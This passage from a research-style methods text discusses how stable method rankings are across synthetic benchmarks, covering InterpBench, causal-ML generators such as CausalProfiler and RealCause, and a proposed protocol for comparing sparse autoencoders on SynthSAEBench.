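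InterpBench and tests on language models differ in their scores as well as their networks. Only InterpBench allows a count of true connections, and tests on language models rely on faithfulness. Ranking methods by both scores on InterpBench would separate the effect of the score from that of the networks. If the faithfulness ranking matches the ranking on language models and the true-connection ranking doesn't, the disagreement comes from the score. If neither matches, the networks are the more likely cause.

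Gupta and colleagues used only one method, ACDC, to compare InterpBench's networks with naturally trained ones, so their comparison can't show whether several methods would rank in the same order on both. Part of this question is easy to check within InterpBench, because the methods can be ranked separately on each of its 86 networks. If the order varies widely between networks, an average over all 86 will hide that variation.

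### Sampling many generators

Researchers in causal machine learning, which estimates the effects of interventions from data, have built tools for testing methods on many generators. With Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025), in *CausalProfiler*, a researcher declares a range of causal models, questions and datasets, and the program draws random examples from it. One test covered four methods based on neural networks, with five seeds, 100 causal models per seed and five questions per model. The average squared errors in estimating the effect of an intervention were:

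| Method | Linear effects, 1,000 samples | Neural-network effects, 1,000 samples | Neural-network effects, larger graphs, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 0.028 | 0.078 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

DCM went from first to last when the effects changed from linear to neural-network functions, and the rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.2. But the average errors don't show that VACA failed to give an answer in 53% of the linear cases, or that DCM's largest error in those cases was about 34. The gap between NCM and CausalNF in the first column is far too small to justify ranking one above the other.

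Random sampling doesn't remove the designer's influence, because an average over the samples still reflects how often the program produces each kind of dataset. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible discrete models, every dataset in the declared range has some chance of appearing, but some kinds may be extremely rare.

*Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) varies one property of a time-series generator at a time. Standardizing the variables cut the leading discovery method's margin over its closest competitor from 0.23 to 0.05 in F1. The method still ranked first, so comparing ranks alone would not have shown that most of its advantage came from the variables' variances.

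The same study found a stable order among four methods for estimating treatment effects. TARNet was best and X-Learner worst on both linear and non-linear data. FlexTENet and SNet swapped second and third place, but they differed by only about 0.01 each time. That meaningless swap alone lowers the rank correlation to 0.8.

Each of the study's results averages ten random seeds, but the seeds changed only the noise in the data. The strengths of the causal links stayed fixed for each graph, so the reported spread is too narrow for a claim about other systems of the same kind. Ferdous and Gani also tested an independently written family of equations, which was difficult for the methods but contained no variance shortcut, the reverse of their own generator. Varying the settings of one generator might not have revealed this difference.

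Fitting a generator to real data doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of methods. In *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) examined RealCause, which trains a model on a real dataset and uses it to generate new data with known effects. They reproduced its published error of 0.17 for a true average effect of 4.02, but over 20 random seeds the average error was 0.38, and one seed gave 1.77. Across 100 versions of the original dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The best method under one seed could be among the worst under another.

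The paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which Curth and colleagues kept the real background variables of a standard dataset and changed only the simulated outcomes, making the treatment effect linear. This changed the ranking of the methods. So even when a generator reproduces many properties of real data, the choice of simulated outcomes can determine which method ranks first.

### A protocol for comparing SAEs

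A test of rank stability on SynthSAEBench could start from the standard configuration and change one factor at a time:

| Factor | Standard | Two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Power law, ordered by tree level | All nearly equal; power law with the order broken |
| Spread of strengths | About 0.5 | None; 2.5 |
| Random correlations | Weak | None; strong |
| Trees | Four levels | None; seven levels |
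| Dimensions | 768 | 256; 1,536 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 2,048; 16,384 |
| Nuisance structure | None | A signal on every input; massive activations on a few |

This gives 15 configurations. For each, the researchers would generate five versions with new random directions and, where relevant, new trees, then train every method once on each version with a new seed. All methods should have the same tuning budget, and tuning should use separate versions.

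Every method is tested on the same five versions, so two methods can be compared by taking the difference between them on each version and averaging the results. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s_d$, their average is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level when it exceeds about 2.5$s_d$ with three versions, 1.2$s_d$ with five and 0.7$s_d$ with ten. Going from three versions to five halves the threshold, so five is a sensible minimum, though close comparisons need more.

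With five methods, the full test requires 375 SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15 to 20 minutes per standard SAE on one H100 processor, so training them all would take around 95 to 125 hours, plus extra time for the wider SAEs and for tuning. The five methods form ten pairs in each configuration, which gives 150 comparisons in total. Even if all the methods were equally good, seven or eight of these comparisons would show a seemingly reliable difference by chance, so an apparent reversal should count only if it reappears on new versions.

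Changing one factor at a time can't reveal effects that depend on combinations of factors. Another 20 configurations with randomly chosen settings would cover some of those combinations. At least one generator should also come from someone who didn't develop any of the methods or write SynthSAEBench.

The report on such a test should include:

- every method's average score and spread in each configuration, along with the scores of random directions and of the planted solution
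- the difference between each pair of methods, with its uncertainty, counting unreliable differences as ties
- the rank correlation with the standard configuration
- the number of failed runs and inactive latents
- the tuning budget and the settings chosen for each method

A paper could then report, for example, that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK in 12 of the 15 configurations, tied in two, and lost in the one where strengths varied widely. The next step would be to measure how much strengths vary in the language model being studied, for instance by training supervised probes for known concepts and measuring the spread of each probe's outputs when its concept is present.
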